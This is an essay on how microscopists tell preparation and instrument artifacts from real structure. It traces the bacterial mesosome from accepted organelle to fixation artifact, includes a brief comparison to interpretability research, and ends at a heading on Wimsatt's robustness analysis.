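# Robustness reasoning: telling instrument artifacts from real structure in microscopy

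## Artifacts and how a specimen becomes an image

Robustness reasoning is the practice of accepting a structure or effect as real because several independent methods detect it. Philosophers of science have argued about it largely through cases from microscopy. Microscopists routinely face the problem it is meant to solve, which is how to tell whether a structure they see belongs to the specimen or comes from the preparation or the instrument.

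Some electron micrographs of bacteria in cross-section show a bag of folded membrane hanging inward from the cell's edge. Biologists named the bag the mesosome and accepted it as an organelle for more than a decade before they rejected it as a product of chemical fixation. They could not settle the question by looking at the untreated bacterium. A light microscope cannot separate details much closer together than about 200 nanometres (Sunil, *Making the Electron Microscope*), and a cell membrane is only a few nanometres thick. An electron microscope can resolve the membrane, but its beam needs a vacuum, which an untreated wet cell does not survive. The specimen under the beam is therefore an object made from the cell over several days.

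### The conventional route

Most pictures of the inside of a bacterium come from thin sections. *Biosynthesis of H2S and Siderophores Targeting Gram‐Negative Bacterial Resistance* (2025) describes a typical protocol in its methods section, and we can follow a single bacterium through it.

The researchers first fixed the bacteria by soaking them in glutaraldehyde for two hours and then in osmium tetroxide for two more. Glutaraldehyde molecules have a reactive group at each end and link neighbouring proteins together. Osmium tetroxide reacts with the double bonds in lipids, which holds membranes in place. Both reagents take time to penetrate and act, and while the cell is dying, membranes can fold or fuse, DNA can clump, and small dissolved molecules can leak away.

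*Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (Grados-Torrez, López-Iglesias and colleagues, 2021) shows how far fixation can rearrange a membrane. The team prepared dense stacks of internal membrane from the same plant cell samples in two ways, by chemical fixation and by very fast freezing under high pressure. The chemically fixed stacks had tight, convoluted, highly repetitive folds, while the frozen ones were smooth and swollen, with no convoluted pattern. The narrow gaps on one side of the membrane measured 10 to 15 nanometres under both treatments, but the spaces on the other side had shrunk and become regular in the chemically fixed cells. Grados-Torrez and colleagues trust the frozen version more, partly because it fits the loose, constantly moving structures they saw in living cells with a light microscope. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of the fixative,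 because the chemically fixed samples were also dehydrated at room temperature and the frozen ones were not.

The next step for our bacterium is also dehydration. Because resin does not mix with water, the researchers replaced the water with ethanol, raising the concentration from 30% to 100%. *Water freeze-drying for high-resolution SEM* (2026) reports that such solvents dissolve lipids out of membranes and make specimens shrink or crack. The paper is about scanning electron microscopy, which images surfaces, but it describes the same ethanol series. Osmium protects some of the lipid by binding it beforehand. The researchers then replaced the ethanol with epoxy resin and hardened it into a block at 60 °C for two days. A poorly infiltrated cell can tear or collapse at this stage.

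How well a cell is preserved depends on the details of the fixation recipe. *Comparison of Two Transmission Electron Microscopy Methods to Visualize Drug-Induced Alterations* reports that, among the mixtures tested on bacteria, one common buffer preserved the cells better than another, and the bacterial membrane was most stable in one blend of fixatives and additives. A microscopist who tunes a recipe this way needs some prior idea of what a well-preserved cell looks like.

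A knife then cuts the block into slices 50 to 90 nanometres thick. A bacterium one micrometre across yields between eleven and twenty slices, and a micrograph shows only one. A round outline in that slice could be a closed bag, a tube cut across, or a fold of the cell's outer membrane whose neck lies in the next slice. Telling these apart requires a series of consecutive slices. The knife can also compress or scratch the slices.

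The slice is still almost blank, because the light elements that make up both cell and resin scatter electrons weakly. Nanninga, a microscopist who worked on bacteria from the 1960s onwards, explains in the memoir *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023) that electron microscopy of such material needs heavy elements to form an image. Researchers usually add uranium, and often lead as well. The protocol in *Outer membrane vesicles from Neisseria gonorrhoeae target PorB to mitochondria* (2018), for example, uses fifteen minutes in uranyl acetate followed by three in lead citrate. The dark lines in the finished image are deposits of metal. Parts of the cell that took up no metal are missing from the image, and lead stain that reacts with carbon dioxide in the air leaves dark grains that were not part of the cell.

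In the last step, an electron beam passes through the slice and magnetic coils focus the electrons that get through. The image is bright where they came through and dark where the specimen scattered or absorbed them. The beam also heats the specimen and breaks it up. Ernst Ruska built the first electron microscope with Max Knoll in 1931. Sunil recounts that when Ruska surpassed the light microscope in 1933, the electrons incinerated his samples. Ruska noticed that thinner foils lasted longer, since fewer electrons lost energy inside them, which is one reason specimens are cut so thin. The lenses can also introduce artifacts. A lens slightly out of focus produces a fringe along every sharp edge, which a reader may mistake for an extra layer.

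### Routes that skip some of the steps

Microscopists have other ways to get a bacterium, or part of one, into the vacuum. Each leaves out some of the treatments above.

| Route | Chemical fixation | Solvent | Resin | Cutting | Heavy metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional thin section | yes | yes | yes | yes | as a stain |
| Negative staining | usually none | none, but the specimen dries | no | no | around the specimen |
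| Freeze-fracture of unfixed cells | no | no | no | no, the cell breaks | as a replica |
| Fast freezing, then freeze-substitution | yes, begun in the cold | yes, begun in the cold | yes | yes | as a stain |
| Frozen-hydrated section | no | no | no | yes, while frozen | no |

In negative staining, the microscopist surrounds the specimen with a solution of a heavy-metal salt and lets it dry. The metal darkens the background, so the specimen looks pale against it. The method is quick and gentle, and it suits viruses, flagella and isolated membranes, but it shows little of the interior of a whole bacterium, which is too thick. Drying can flatten the specimen, and which structures appear can depend on the stain. In one early study of a diseased plant, microscopists found only spherical viruses with one stain and only rod-shaped viruses with another. The plant turned out to have two infections,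 and each stain had shown one virus and missed the other.

Freeze-fracture needs no fixative, solvent, resin or knife. The microscopist freezes the cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, and evaporates metal onto the broken surface at an angle, so that raised parts collect metal and leave bare shadows behind them. The cell is then removed, and the electron beam passes through the thin metal replica. Researchers still use the technique. *Revealing Cell Envelope Heterogeneity in Two Stable Escherichia coli L-Forms* (2026) applied it to bacteria frozen in liquid propane and fractured at −150 °C. Nanninga recalls that yeast cells frozen for this purpose could go on growing after thawing. This is good evidence that freezing had not badly damaged them, though a cell can survive small rearrangements of its membranes. The main limitation is that a replica shows only what lay along the fracture. Microscopists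 can also freeze-fracture cells treated with a fixative and compare them with untreated ones to see what the fixative did.

Cryofixation preserves a cell by freezing it instead of using a chemical fixative. If the temperature drops fast enough, the water in the cell sets as a glass before ice crystals can form and push the contents aside. High pressure helps because it hinders crystal growth. The term "cryofixation" doesn't specify what happens to the frozen cell next, which varies. In freeze-substitution, the cell goes into cold solvent, which gradually replaces the ice. *Peptidoglycan-Binding Anchor Is a Pseudomonas aeruginosa OmpA Family Lipoprotein* used this method on bacteria, which spent 48 hours at −90 °C in acetone with osmium tetroxide and uranyl acetate, were warmed by five degrees an hour, and were then embedded in resin hardened at 60 °C. The advantage is that the ice locks the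 membranes in place before the chemicals can reach them, but the specimen still goes through osmium, solvent, resin, cutting and staining.

The other option is to keep the cell frozen throughout, cut it frozen and image it unstained. Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, reported that such sections contain no artifacts of fixation, staining or dehydration, since the method omits those steps. The sections did have severe cutting damage, but they argued that a trained observer can discount it because it always lines up with the direction of the cut. Twenty years later, Matias, Al-Amoudi and colleagues (2003), in *Cryo-Transmission Electron Microscopy of Frozen-Hydrated Sections of Escherichia coli and Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, reached a resolution of about 2 nanometres with bacteria frozen under high pressure. Both groups added a protective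 substance to the cells before freezing (glucose, in the 1983 work), so even these cells were treated before imaging. Freezing can also disturb the specimen. *Water freeze-drying for high-resolution SEM* mentions a pond organism, *Spirostomum ambiguum*, that contracts in response to the vibrations and pressure changes of the freezing machine.

### What an artifact is

If every way of imaging a cell alters it, alteration alone cannot make something an artifact. A stained membrane is heavily altered but may still show accurately where the membrane was.

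The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen observed a laboratory at Princeton where two researchers spent months trying to convince peer reviewers that their main finding was a result. One reviewer had called it an artifact, and the researchers replied that the reviewer misunderstood the term. Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition in the philosophy of science, found none, and wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver. *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, an article from their university, WashU, describes the definition's two parts. In the causal part, an experiment is supposed to connect the thing under study to the data through a certain chain of causes, and an artifact enters when a deviant process breaks into that chain. In the pragmatic part, the right chain depends on what the researcher wants to know.

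Their example is the kidney stone, which produces a sparkle on an ultrasound screen. Nothing in the kidney sparkles, so an anatomist has to disregard it, but a doctor looking for stones can use it because it reveals that something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way. In a close parallel from bacteriology, researchers for *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* grew *Bacillus subtilis* for twelve hours with and without diaphorin, a toxic compound from an insect's bacterial partner. They often found membrane bags resembling mesosomes in the treated cells, but such bags were inconspicuous in the untreated ones. The researchers accept that chemical fixation produces the bags, but still read them as a sign that diaphorin had altered the membranes, since the fixative had acted on both groups and the bags were common only in the treated one.

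Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, reports that Marcel Weber treats artifacts as unreliable data and Francesco Guala treats them as mistaken interpretations of data. She thinks each is partly right. On her account, a researcher infers a result from data using background assumptions about how the data arose, and an artifact is a conclusion drawn using a false assumption of this kind. The mesosome fits this account, because microscopists assumed that their images recorded something already in the cell when the preparation had put it there. In ordinary laboratory speech, though, the artifact is the bag of membrane itself rather than the belief about it.

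The most useful definition for microscopy uses "artifact" for a thing, as laboratories do, but also requires that somebody be mistaken about it. An artifact is an apparent structure or effect that the preparation, the instrument or the analysis produced and that somebody takes for one in the specimen, meaning the cell as it was before anyone treated it. By this definition, the diaphorin researchers were not misled by an artifact, but somebody who drew the same bags into a diagram of bacterial anatomy would be.

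### Preparation, imaging, interpretation

Artifacts also differ in where they arise, and the difference decides what kind of check could catch them.

An artifact of preparation is physically present in the specimen. If the fixative folded a membrane into a bag, the section contains a bag, which the microscope records accurately and a second microscope will record again. Only preparing the cells differently can expose the artifact. Nanninga did this around 1967, when he freeze-fractured *B. subtilis* and found mesosomes in cells he had first treated with osmium tetroxide but none in unfixed cells.

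Imaging artifacts come from the beam, the lenses or the detector. Examples include the fringe along an out-of-focus edge and a hole that the electrons have burned in the section, even though the hole is by then a real feature of the section. Refocusing the lens, lowering the electron dose or moving the section to another instrument may reveal these artifacts. None of these checks would identify a bag as an artifact if it was already in the section before imaging.

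Artifacts of interpretation arise when someone reads the picture. Hans Moor, whose group invented freeze-fracture, and his colleague Mühlethaler at first believed that the crack ran along the surfaces of a membrane, so that a replica showed its outer or inner face. In 1966 Daniel Branton argued that the crack splits the membrane down its fatty middle. The replicas were the same on either view, but the structures in them were not where the inventors had placed them. Nanninga tested Branton's view by keeping the half of the broken specimen that people normally threw away and making replicas of both halves. To find the same bacterium in both replicas, he printed each at about ten square metres, laid the prints on the library floor and walked over them with a pointing stick. His results supported Branton, but Branton's view was slow to win acceptance, partly, Nanninga thinks, because it contradicted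 the inventors of the technique. Computer analysis can also produce artifacts of interpretation. A program that searches thousands of noisy images for a given shape and averages the best matches can return that shape when none of the images contains it.

A single picture can mislead because of how the specimen was prepared and how the image is interpreted. *The Bacterial Nucleoid* (2023), a memoir by one of Nanninga's colleagues, describes thin sections of *Escherichia coli* in which clumped threads of DNA ran out towards the cell membrane. Woutera van Iterson, who directed the Amsterdam laboratory, thought they confirmed a theory current at the time, that bacterial DNA is attached to the membrane. Nanninga was sceptical. The fixative probably caused the clumping, and van Iterson interpreted the clumped threads as attached because the theory led her to expect it.

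Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained neural network represents and computes internally, face the same question. The network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them, so researchers analyze them with a method such as a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites the numbers as a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They report the output as the network's "features". A feature found this way may be something the network uses or something the analysis produced, and researchers can't see the network's features without some such method.

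## The mesosome, from accepted organelle to fixation artifact

In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier cut some of the first thin sections of bacteria. They found dense spots near the edge of *Bacillus cereus* and called them "peripheral bodies". Higgins and Daneo-Moore, in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974), think these were mesosomes whose membranes could not be resolved in the early sections. By 1960 Fitz-James could see the membranes. He described a dense mass of membrane-like material inside the cell, joined to the cell membrane, and at Robertson's suggestion called it the mesosome. Nanninga recalls that in *Bacillus megaterium* the body lay in the middle of the cell, which explains the prefix "meso-".

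In *Formation and Structure of Mesosomes in Myxococcus xanthus* (1965), Voelz traces two other names for the mesosome, "chondrioid" and "plasmalemmosome", to 1958 and 1963, and remarks that the structure seems to be ubiquitous in bacteria. The best examples came from Gram-positive species, which have a thick wall and a single membrane. Voelz also lists reports from Gram-negative species, which have a thin wall and a second membrane outside it, including *Escherichia coli* and the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea.

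Better fixation did much to make this possible. The osmium recipes for animal cells worked poorly on bacteria, so Antoinette Ryter, Kellenberger and their colleagues in Geneva developed a new one in the 1950s. Ryter (1983) recalls that the finest fibrils in the region holding the DNA appeared with 1% osmium tetroxide in a slightly acid buffer containing calcium and amino acids, followed by uranyl acetate. The group judged the recipe largely by how the DNA looked. Many laboratories then used it to study membranes, often adding about 0.1% osmium to the living culture before the main fixation. By 1983, more than 890 publications had cited the work. Many of the published mesosomes, from different species and laboratories, had therefore undergone nearly the same chemical treatment.

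### What mesosomes were supposed to do

Chapman and Hillier saw their peripheral bodies close to the septum, the new cross-wall that a bacterium builds when it divides, and guessed that the bodies helped to build it. Later proposals were also based on where mesosomes lay and how many a cell had. Higgins and Daneo-Moore list proposed roles in energy production, the copying and separation of DNA, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation, nitrification and spore formation. Biochemists had trouble testing any of these because they could not purify mesosomes. As Salton pointed out in 1971, nobody had shown that any enzyme or other chemical occurred only in mesosomes, so there was no reliable way to tell whether a sample contained only mesosomes.

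The most influential proposal gave the mesosome a role in separating copied DNA. Animal and plant cells pull their copied chromosomes apart with a spindle of protein fibres, but bacteria appeared to have no spindle. In 1963 Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin suggested that the bacterial chromosome is attached to the cell membrane and that, after it has been copied, new membrane grows between the two points of attachment and carries the copies apart. Ryter cut *Bacillus subtilis* into consecutive slices and found the nucleoid, the region containing the DNA, in contact with mesosomes. Nanninga explains that in the model Ryter built from these slices, the mesosome ties the nucleoid to the membrane and then divides in two, so that each copy of the DNA moves away with one half.

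Ryter thought that *E. coli* was an exception, that it lacked mesosomes like those of *B. subtilis* and that its nucleoid must be attached directly to the membrane. But Pontefract, Bergeron and Thatcher (1969), in *Mesosomes in Escherichia coli*, reported clearly defined mesosomes in bacteria grown in a synthetic medium and fixed with osmium. The mesosomes seemed to develop in dividing cells as coiled infoldings of the membrane, and the mature ones linked the membrane to the nucleoid. From their arrangement, the team proposed that two separate mesosomes, one at each pole, divide the DNA between the daughter cells. The evidence for this was a series of pictures of different dead cells, which the team had to arrange into a sequence of development.

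Van Iterson, the head of Nanninga's laboratory, proposed a different function. In 1961 she called the bodies chondrioids because she thought they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the organelles that carry out respiration in animal and plant cells. She later found that they strongly reduced tellurite, a salt that respiring cells convert into dark, electron-dense deposits. This suggested that the respiratory enzymes were in the mesosome. By 1971 other researchers doubted that the deposits showed where the enzymes were, and she had begun to look for cytochrome oxidase, a respiratory enzyme, instead.

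### Vesicles outside the cell, and a response to drugs

If fixation creates mesosomes, no mesosome should be able to leave the cell before fixation. van Iterson and Groen (1971), in *DNA-Membrane Complexes of Bacillus subtilis*, used a procedure that seemed to make mesosomes do so. They set living bacteria in small blocks of agar and soaked the blocks in 0.3 molar sucrose and lysozyme, an enzyme that digests the cell wall. In such a solution, the bacteria push small tubes and vesicles of membrane out through the surface. They then fixed the material overnight in osmium. In the sections, they saw fine fibrils, which they took for DNA, touching the expelled vesicles at many points.

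They trusted the preparation because both the vesicles and the DNA had left the cell during digestion at 37 °C, well before fixation. They also saw no compelling reason to think the two had come out separately and then stuck together. In other preparations, whole round pockets of vesicles had come out intact, with fibrils inside them.

The argument shows that osmium was not needed to bring the vesicles out, but the treatment that did so was harsh. Van Iterson and Groen reported that digestion at 37 °C removed parts of the cell membrane, and some of the membrane outside the cells may have come from there. They replied that no ribosomes or pieces of cytoplasm had escaped through the gaps. Highton had suggested in 1970 that the vesicles were products of membrane breaking down within the mesosome. Van Iterson and Groen thought this made no difference to their conclusion about DNA, but they wanted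 the contacts confirmed by another technique.

In *Electron Microscopy During Release and Purification of Mesosomal Vesicles and Protoplast Membranes*, Popkin, Theodore and Cole (1971) found that mesosomes in thin sections of *Staphylococcus aureus* consisted of vesicles 35 to 50 nanometres across. When they removed the cell wall with an enzyme in a concentrated buffer, the cells extruded vesicles of the same size. The two methods seemed to have found the same structure. The match could also mean that the *S. aureus* membrane tends to break into vesicles of about that size when disturbed, whether by a fixative or by the loss of the wall.

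Mesosomes also changed with the physiology of the cell. In 1972, Higgins and Daneo-Moore used drugs to block either DNA or protein synthesis in *Streptococcus faecalis*, a round bacterium that divides about every half hour at body temperature. They then fixed the cells with glutaraldehyde followed by osmium and measured the area of the mesosomes in the sections. Mesosomes shrank when DNA synthesis stopped quickly, and grew when protein synthesis was blocked but DNA synthesis continued. Half an hour of chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that blocks protein synthesis, raised the average mesosome area by some 85% over untreated cells, while the share of sections with a mesosome stayed at roughly three-quarters. In their later paper, they found a near doubling after osmium fixation too.

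They concluded that mesosomes are real because experimenters could control their size by changing what the cell was doing. This was stronger evidence than another sighting, since a knife scratch or a speck of stain would not grow when a cell stops making protein. But the cells had all been fixed before anyone measured them. A drug that changed how much membrane a cell had, or how easily that membrane folded, would also change the size of a bag that the fixative made.

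Other observations suggested that the fixative affected the mesosome's appearance. Pate and Ordal (1967), in *The Fine Structure of Chondrococcus columnaris*, saw convoluted tubules wrapped in a membrane when they fixed that species with osmium alone, and a different arrangement when they used glutaraldehyde first. In *S. faecalis*, the mesosome looked like a loose, stalked bag of tubes and vesicles after glutaraldehyde, but like a tightly packed onion after osmium. Microscopists who believed the mesosome was a real organelle could attribute these differences to one reagent preserving it better than the other.

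### Nanninga's unfixed cells

Freeze-fracture made it possible to examine bacteria that had not been exposed to a fixative, and its first results supported the view that the mesosome was real. In *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching*, Nanninga (1968) used freeze-etching, a version of the technique in which some ice evaporates from the broken surface before it is coated with metal. In directly frozen cells, he found mesosomes whose envelope had blunt protrusions on its outer side, was smooth on its inner side and differed from the rest of the cell membrane. He also treated some cells with osmium before freezing them and found the membranes surprisingly well preserved. He could distinguish the nucleoid from the cytoplasm, and see the mesosome lying against the nucleoid, only in some of these fixed cells.

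Three years later, Nanninga had come to doubt the structure he had described. According to Higgins and Daneo-Moore's summary of his 1971 paper, he found only a few mesosomes in young unfixed cells of *B. subtilis* but large numbers in cells fixed with osmium. The comparison was qualitative. He saw two possible explanations. Mesosomes might exist in living cells but need a fixative to hold them together during freezing, or young cells might have none and the fixative might cause them to form by disturbing membrane metabolism.

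More than fifty years later, Nanninga recalled that mesosomes did not show in unfixed cells, but the papers report exceptions. Besides the 1968 descriptions and the few mesosomes in young cells, he found mesosomes in unfixed cells that had been stored overnight in the cold. Those who believed in the organelle could take that as proof that it needs no fixative, but it also suggested to doubters that cold storage, like chemical fixation, could produce mesosomes.

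Nanninga writes that when he presented the observations at conferences, he met with disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility. He ended the 1971 paper with a warning that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes from chemically fixed material. He now says this was milder than what he thought, though the diagram he published with it made his opinion clear. His own laboratory was also divided. Van Iterson and Groen published their DNA contacts in the same journal in the same year, and cited Nanninga's 1968 paper for its account of the mesosome's envelope. *The Bacterial Nucleoid* describes "emotional and unsolvable discussions about mesosomes" over the micrographs of fixed and frozen cells.

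### Counting mesosomes in *Streptococcus faecalis*

Higgins and Daneo-Moore had just published evidence that mesosomes are real, so they were well placed to test Nanninga's doubts. In 1974 they reported how often mesosomes appeared in *S. faecalis* under various treatments. For each treatment, they examined at least fifty cells that had broken lengthwise through the middle, usually from two separate experiments. They left out fractures with smeared cytoplasm because mesosomes were rarely visible there.

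| Treatment before freezing | 20% glycerol added | Fractures showing a mesosome |
|---|---|---|
| None, frozen directly from the culture | no | 2% |
| None, collected in a centrifuge at 37 °C | no | 2% |
| None, collected in a centrifuge at 37 °C | yes | 27% |
| Chilled in an ice bath | no | 13% |
| Poured over ice | no | 6% |
| Poured over ice | yes | 50% |
| Glutaraldehyde for an hour | no | 72% |
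| Glutaraldehyde for an hour | yes | 63% |
| Osmium tetroxide for half an hour | no | 65% |
| Osmium tetroxide for half an hour | yes | 55% |

In unfixed cells without glycerol, an average of 5.3% of fractures showed mesosomes. That is about 8% of the frequency in fixed cells, hence the 92% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. After glutaraldehyde fixation, thin sectioning and freeze fracturing gave similar results, with mesosomes in 78% of sections and 72% of fractures. The 65% figure for osmium-fixed cells is less reliable, because those cells fractured badly and the figure comes from the best fractures. In most of the osmium experiments, the frequency was between 8% and 14%.

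Higgins and Daneo-Moore first tested the second of Nanninga's explanations, that fixation disturbs the metabolism of the membrane. They knew from their 1972 work that mesosomes enlarged when cells could not make protein but went on making DNA and taking up glycerol, a building block of membrane lipids. If a fixative stopped protein synthesis before the other processes, it might create the same imbalance while the cell was dying. They gave the bacteria radioactive ingredients for DNA, RNA, protein and lipid, added fixative and measured how much more the cells took up. Both fixatives shut down all four too quickly for a dying cell to grow a mesosome.

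This rules out the possibility that a fixative produces mesosomes by making new membrane, but it could still produce them by folding membrane that the cell already has. Higgins and Daneo-Moore instead proposed that unfixed cells do contain mesosomes and that freeze-fracture usually fails to show them.

Their reasoning depended on the path of the crack. A crack that runs along the inside of a membrane leaves a curved surface that stands out in the replica, while one that cuts straight across leaves only a faint trace of the membrane's edge in the granular cytoplasm. Every mesosome they had seen in an unfixed cell showed the curved surface. Perhaps the crack nearly always cuts across the mesosome in unfixed cells, and glutaraldehyde makes it run along the membrane instead. Osmium might rearrange the membrane so that even a crosswise break becomes visible.

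Their best evidence came from glycerol, which microscopists add to cells to limit ice damage and which is not a fixative. In chilled cells, glycerol raised the frequency of mesosomes from 6% to 50%, and most of those mesosomes were at the septum, as in fixed cells. Higgins and Daneo-Moore inferred that the mesosomes had already been there and that glycerol had changed how they broke. They also concluded that mesosomes do not need a chemical fixative to hold them together.

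Higgins and Daneo-Moore then tested the idea on the cell membrane, where glycerol and glutaraldehyde should also encourage a crack to run along the membrane. They compared the two kinds of break there and found no difference between treated and untreated cells. They suggested that mesosomal membrane may respond differently because it may have a different chemical composition and lies in different surroundings. That is possible, but it saves the hypothesis by assuming that an unseen membrane has a special property. Glycerol at 20% is also a considerable shock to a cell, particularly one that has just been put on ice. Some of the mesosomes in those cells had turned inside out into the space beneath the wall, which Higgins and Daneo-Moore thought might be a reaction to sudden cooling. The table is equally consistent with glycerol and cold creating mesosomes and with glycerol revealing them.

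Belief in the organelle did not depend on this argument, and other laboratories went on describing it. In the same month, *Mesosome Structure in Chromobacterium violaceum* (Rucinsky and Cota-Robles, 1974) reported up to four mesosomes in a single cell of this Gram-negative species. It also reported that washing the cells in a dilute buffer stretched the mesosome's neck.

### From a hidden organelle to a precursor

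Two years later Higgins and Daneo-Moore, now working with Tsien, studied fixation with glutaraldehyde, which gradually cross-links a cell's proteins. They found that mesosomes became visible in freeze fractures over the same time course as the cross-linking. This timing alone does not show that mesosomes are artifacts, because cross-linking might make an existing organelle visible.

The positions of the mesosomes are harder to reconcile with that view. As fixation continued, the body of each mesosome moved towards the centre of the cell while its attachment at the septum stayed in place. It moved much faster at 37 °C than at 3 °C. A mesosome seen deep in the cytoplasm after a long fixation had therefore been farther from the centre a little earlier. If *B. megaterium* behaves the same way, the fixative helped put the body in the middle of the cell, the position that gave the mesosome its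 name.

In response, the group proposed that undisturbed cells contain precursors of mesosomes, which change state when the cell is exposed to a fixative or physically disturbed. Freeze-fracture can show them only after that change. This was a considerable retreat from the 1974 position, because a precursor need not be a bag of membrane. It might be only a region near the septum that is prone to fold.

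In the same year, Silva and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether bacterial mesosomes were real structures or artifacts. They combined microscopy with biochemical experiments and, according to Nanninga, extensively explored how the structure of mesosomes varies after chemical fixation. A real organelle can also look different in different reagents, so variation alone is weak evidence that the reagent created it. Showing that a change in the fixation procedure could remove mesosomes altogether would be stronger evidence.

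*Creation of artifactual internal membranes during fixation of Methanobacterium thermoautotrophicum* (1987) tested whether fixation produces the internal membranes seen in one species. Microscopists had seen mesosomes and other internal membranes in methane-producing microbes and had speculated that the cells used them to make methane and store energy. When the researchers fixed *Methanobacterium* in 2.5% glutaraldehyde, the cells always had internal membranes if the buffer was phosphate and none if it was cacodylate. Cells fixed in 0.1% osmium also had the membranes, but cells fixed in 1% osmium with cacodylate did not, nor did freeze-fractured or freeze-substituted cells. The researchers concluded that in this species the membranes are artifacts of poor fixation.

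Here, mesosomes were absent from some chemically fixed cells as well as from the frozen ones, which makes it difficult to argue that a fixative is needed to preserve a fragile organelle. A defender of the mesosome would have to say that glutaraldehyde preserves it in phosphate buffer but destroys it in cacodylate buffer, and that freezing also destroys or hides it. This result comes from one methane-producing microbe, though, and does not by itself show what happens in *B. subtilis*.

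Fast freezing settled the question for bacteria more generally. In the title of a 1981 paper, Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy called bacterial mesosomes method-dependent artifacts. Two years later, Dubochet and colleagues reported that their frozen, unstained sections confirmed this. The sections were detailed enough to show mesosomes if they had been present. They resolved the bacterial envelope to about 3 nanometres and showed a single membrane 5.5 nanometres thick in *S. aureus*, the species in which Popkin and colleagues had described mesosomes full of vesicles 35 to 50 nanometres across.

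Frozen sections also ruled out the explanation that Higgins and Daneo-Moore had offered in 1974, because a knife cuts through whatever is in its path, whereas a crack can follow a membrane or cross it. The cells did contain added glucose, but the usual concern is that such additives create structures, and here the structure was missing. A defender of the mesosome would have to suppose that glucose or fast freezing makes it disappear, even though glycerol had made it more common.

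By then the mesosome was also less needed to explain how chromosomes separate. In 1972 Singer and Nicolson had described biological membranes as fluid, with lipids and proteins that move within them. Nanninga points out that DNA attached to a fluid membrane would not travel reliably with it. Researchers looking for something that pulls the chromosomes apart turned to the growing cell wall instead. This did not show that the mesosome was absent, but it left fewer people with a reason to defend it.

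Li, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria*, still describe mesosomes as unique bacterial structures that should take part in several fundamental processes. Most of the later interest has come from philosophers, who disagree about what the episode teaches. Nicolas Rasmussen uses it to argue against robustness, Sylvia Culp uses the same experiments to defend it, and Robert Hudson thinks microscopists relied on a procedure they knew to be reliable.

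### How a fixative could fold a membrane

The experiments constrain the mechanism fairly well, although this account is reconstructed from work on several species. The fixative first injures the cell membrane. *The Bacterial Nucleoid* notes that fixation makes it permeable, so the cell can no longer control what passes in and out. Higgins and Daneo-Moore showed with their radioactive ingredients that growth stops almost at once, so any structure that forms afterward must come from existing membrane.

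The injured membrane can still move for a while, because glutaraldehyde acts mainly on proteins and lipids remain fluid until something binds them. As glutaraldehyde links neighbouring proteins, it can draw patches of membrane into a fold. This is likely to happen at the septum, since most mesosomes in *S. faecalis* hang from it. The fold then moves inwards, faster in a warm cell than in a cold one. Contact with the DNA, which also clumps during fixation, might help to pull the fold, but the timing experiments do not show what pulls it. Further fixation holds the fold in place, and the osmium and other heavy metals make it visible.

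On this account, mesosomes form when a weak or slow fixative damages the membrane and leaves it time to rearrange, whereas a fast fixative locks the membrane in place. The difference between 0.1% and 1% osmium in *Methanobacterium* fits this, although the buffer differed too. So does the absence of mesosomes from cells frozen quickly. If the account is right, the weak dose of osmium that many laboratories gave their bacteria before the main fixation was likely to produce mesosomes. Speed is unlikely to be the only factor, because the result also depended on the buffer, and the glutaraldehyde concentration was the same in both *Methanobacterium* preparations.

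Mesosomes can also appear without a chemical reaction. Nanninga found them in unfixed cells after cold storage, and Higgins and Daneo-Moore found them in half their fractures after chilling cells and then adding glycerol. All of these treatments disturb the membrane before the cell freezes, and the 1976 paper's term "physical insult" describes them well enough. The term may also cover the procedure that drives vesicles out of the cell, since it strips the wall from a bacterium in a concentrated solution.

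Folding could also explain the 1972 results, which had seemed to favour a real organelle. Cells treated with chloramphenicol stopped growing but continued to take up glycerol, and Higgins and Daneo-Moore found that nearly all the glycerol that stayed in the cells went into lipids and one other component of the membrane. Such a cell may end up with more membrane than its volume requires, so more membrane would fold during fixation and form a larger mesosome. The mesosome's size would then reflect the amount of excess membrane in the living cell, even though the living cell had no mesosome. Higgins and Daneo-Moore did not test this explanation.

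The main difficulty for the artifact explanation is the amount of membrane. Rucinsky and Cota-Robles estimated that each mesosome in *C. violaceum* might add 30% to the cell's total membrane surface. If that membrane came from the cell's surface, the surface would have lost nearly a quarter of the total to a single mesosome, and far more to four. A cell that shrinks as it loses water could spare some membrane, but probably not that much. If it could not, either the estimate is too high or this species had some internal membrane before fixation. The case against the mesosome as a general bacterial organelle can hold even if some folds in some species were real.

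### Folds in drug-treated bacteria

Microscopists have since found folds like mesosomes in bacteria exposed to certain antibiotics or to defensins, small proteins that animals use to kill microbes. They usually interpret the folds as a sign that the substance has damaged the cell membrane or wall. The cells treated with diaphorin, the toxin from an insect's bacterial partner, belong in the same category.

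A drug that inserts itself into a membrane or weakens the wall may make the membrane buckle while the bacterium is still alive. The fold is then damage that the preparation did not cause, and a micrograph that shows it is accurate. Calling the fold an organelle would still be a mistake about its function and origin.

Alternatively, the drug may leave the membrane flat but easier to fold, for instance by loosening its attachment to the wall or leaving the cell with surplus membrane, and the fixative then folds it. In this case the damage is real, but the bag forms during preparation and becomes an artifact if someone takes it for the shape of the membrane in the treated cell. Both processes can occur in the same bacterium, when the drug makes a small fold that grows into a large bag in the fixative.

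If treated and untreated cells have both been through the same fixative, comparing them shows only that the drug made a difference, not which of these possibilities is correct. To find out whether the fold was there before fixation, a researcher would have to divide the drug-treated cells, freezing one half quickly and fixing the other half chemically. Folds in both halves would point to damage in the living cell, while folds in only the chemically fixed half would mean that the drug had made the membrane susceptible and the fixative had folded it. The diaphorin researchers gave this second explanation for the bags they saw.

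## Wimsatt's robustness analysis

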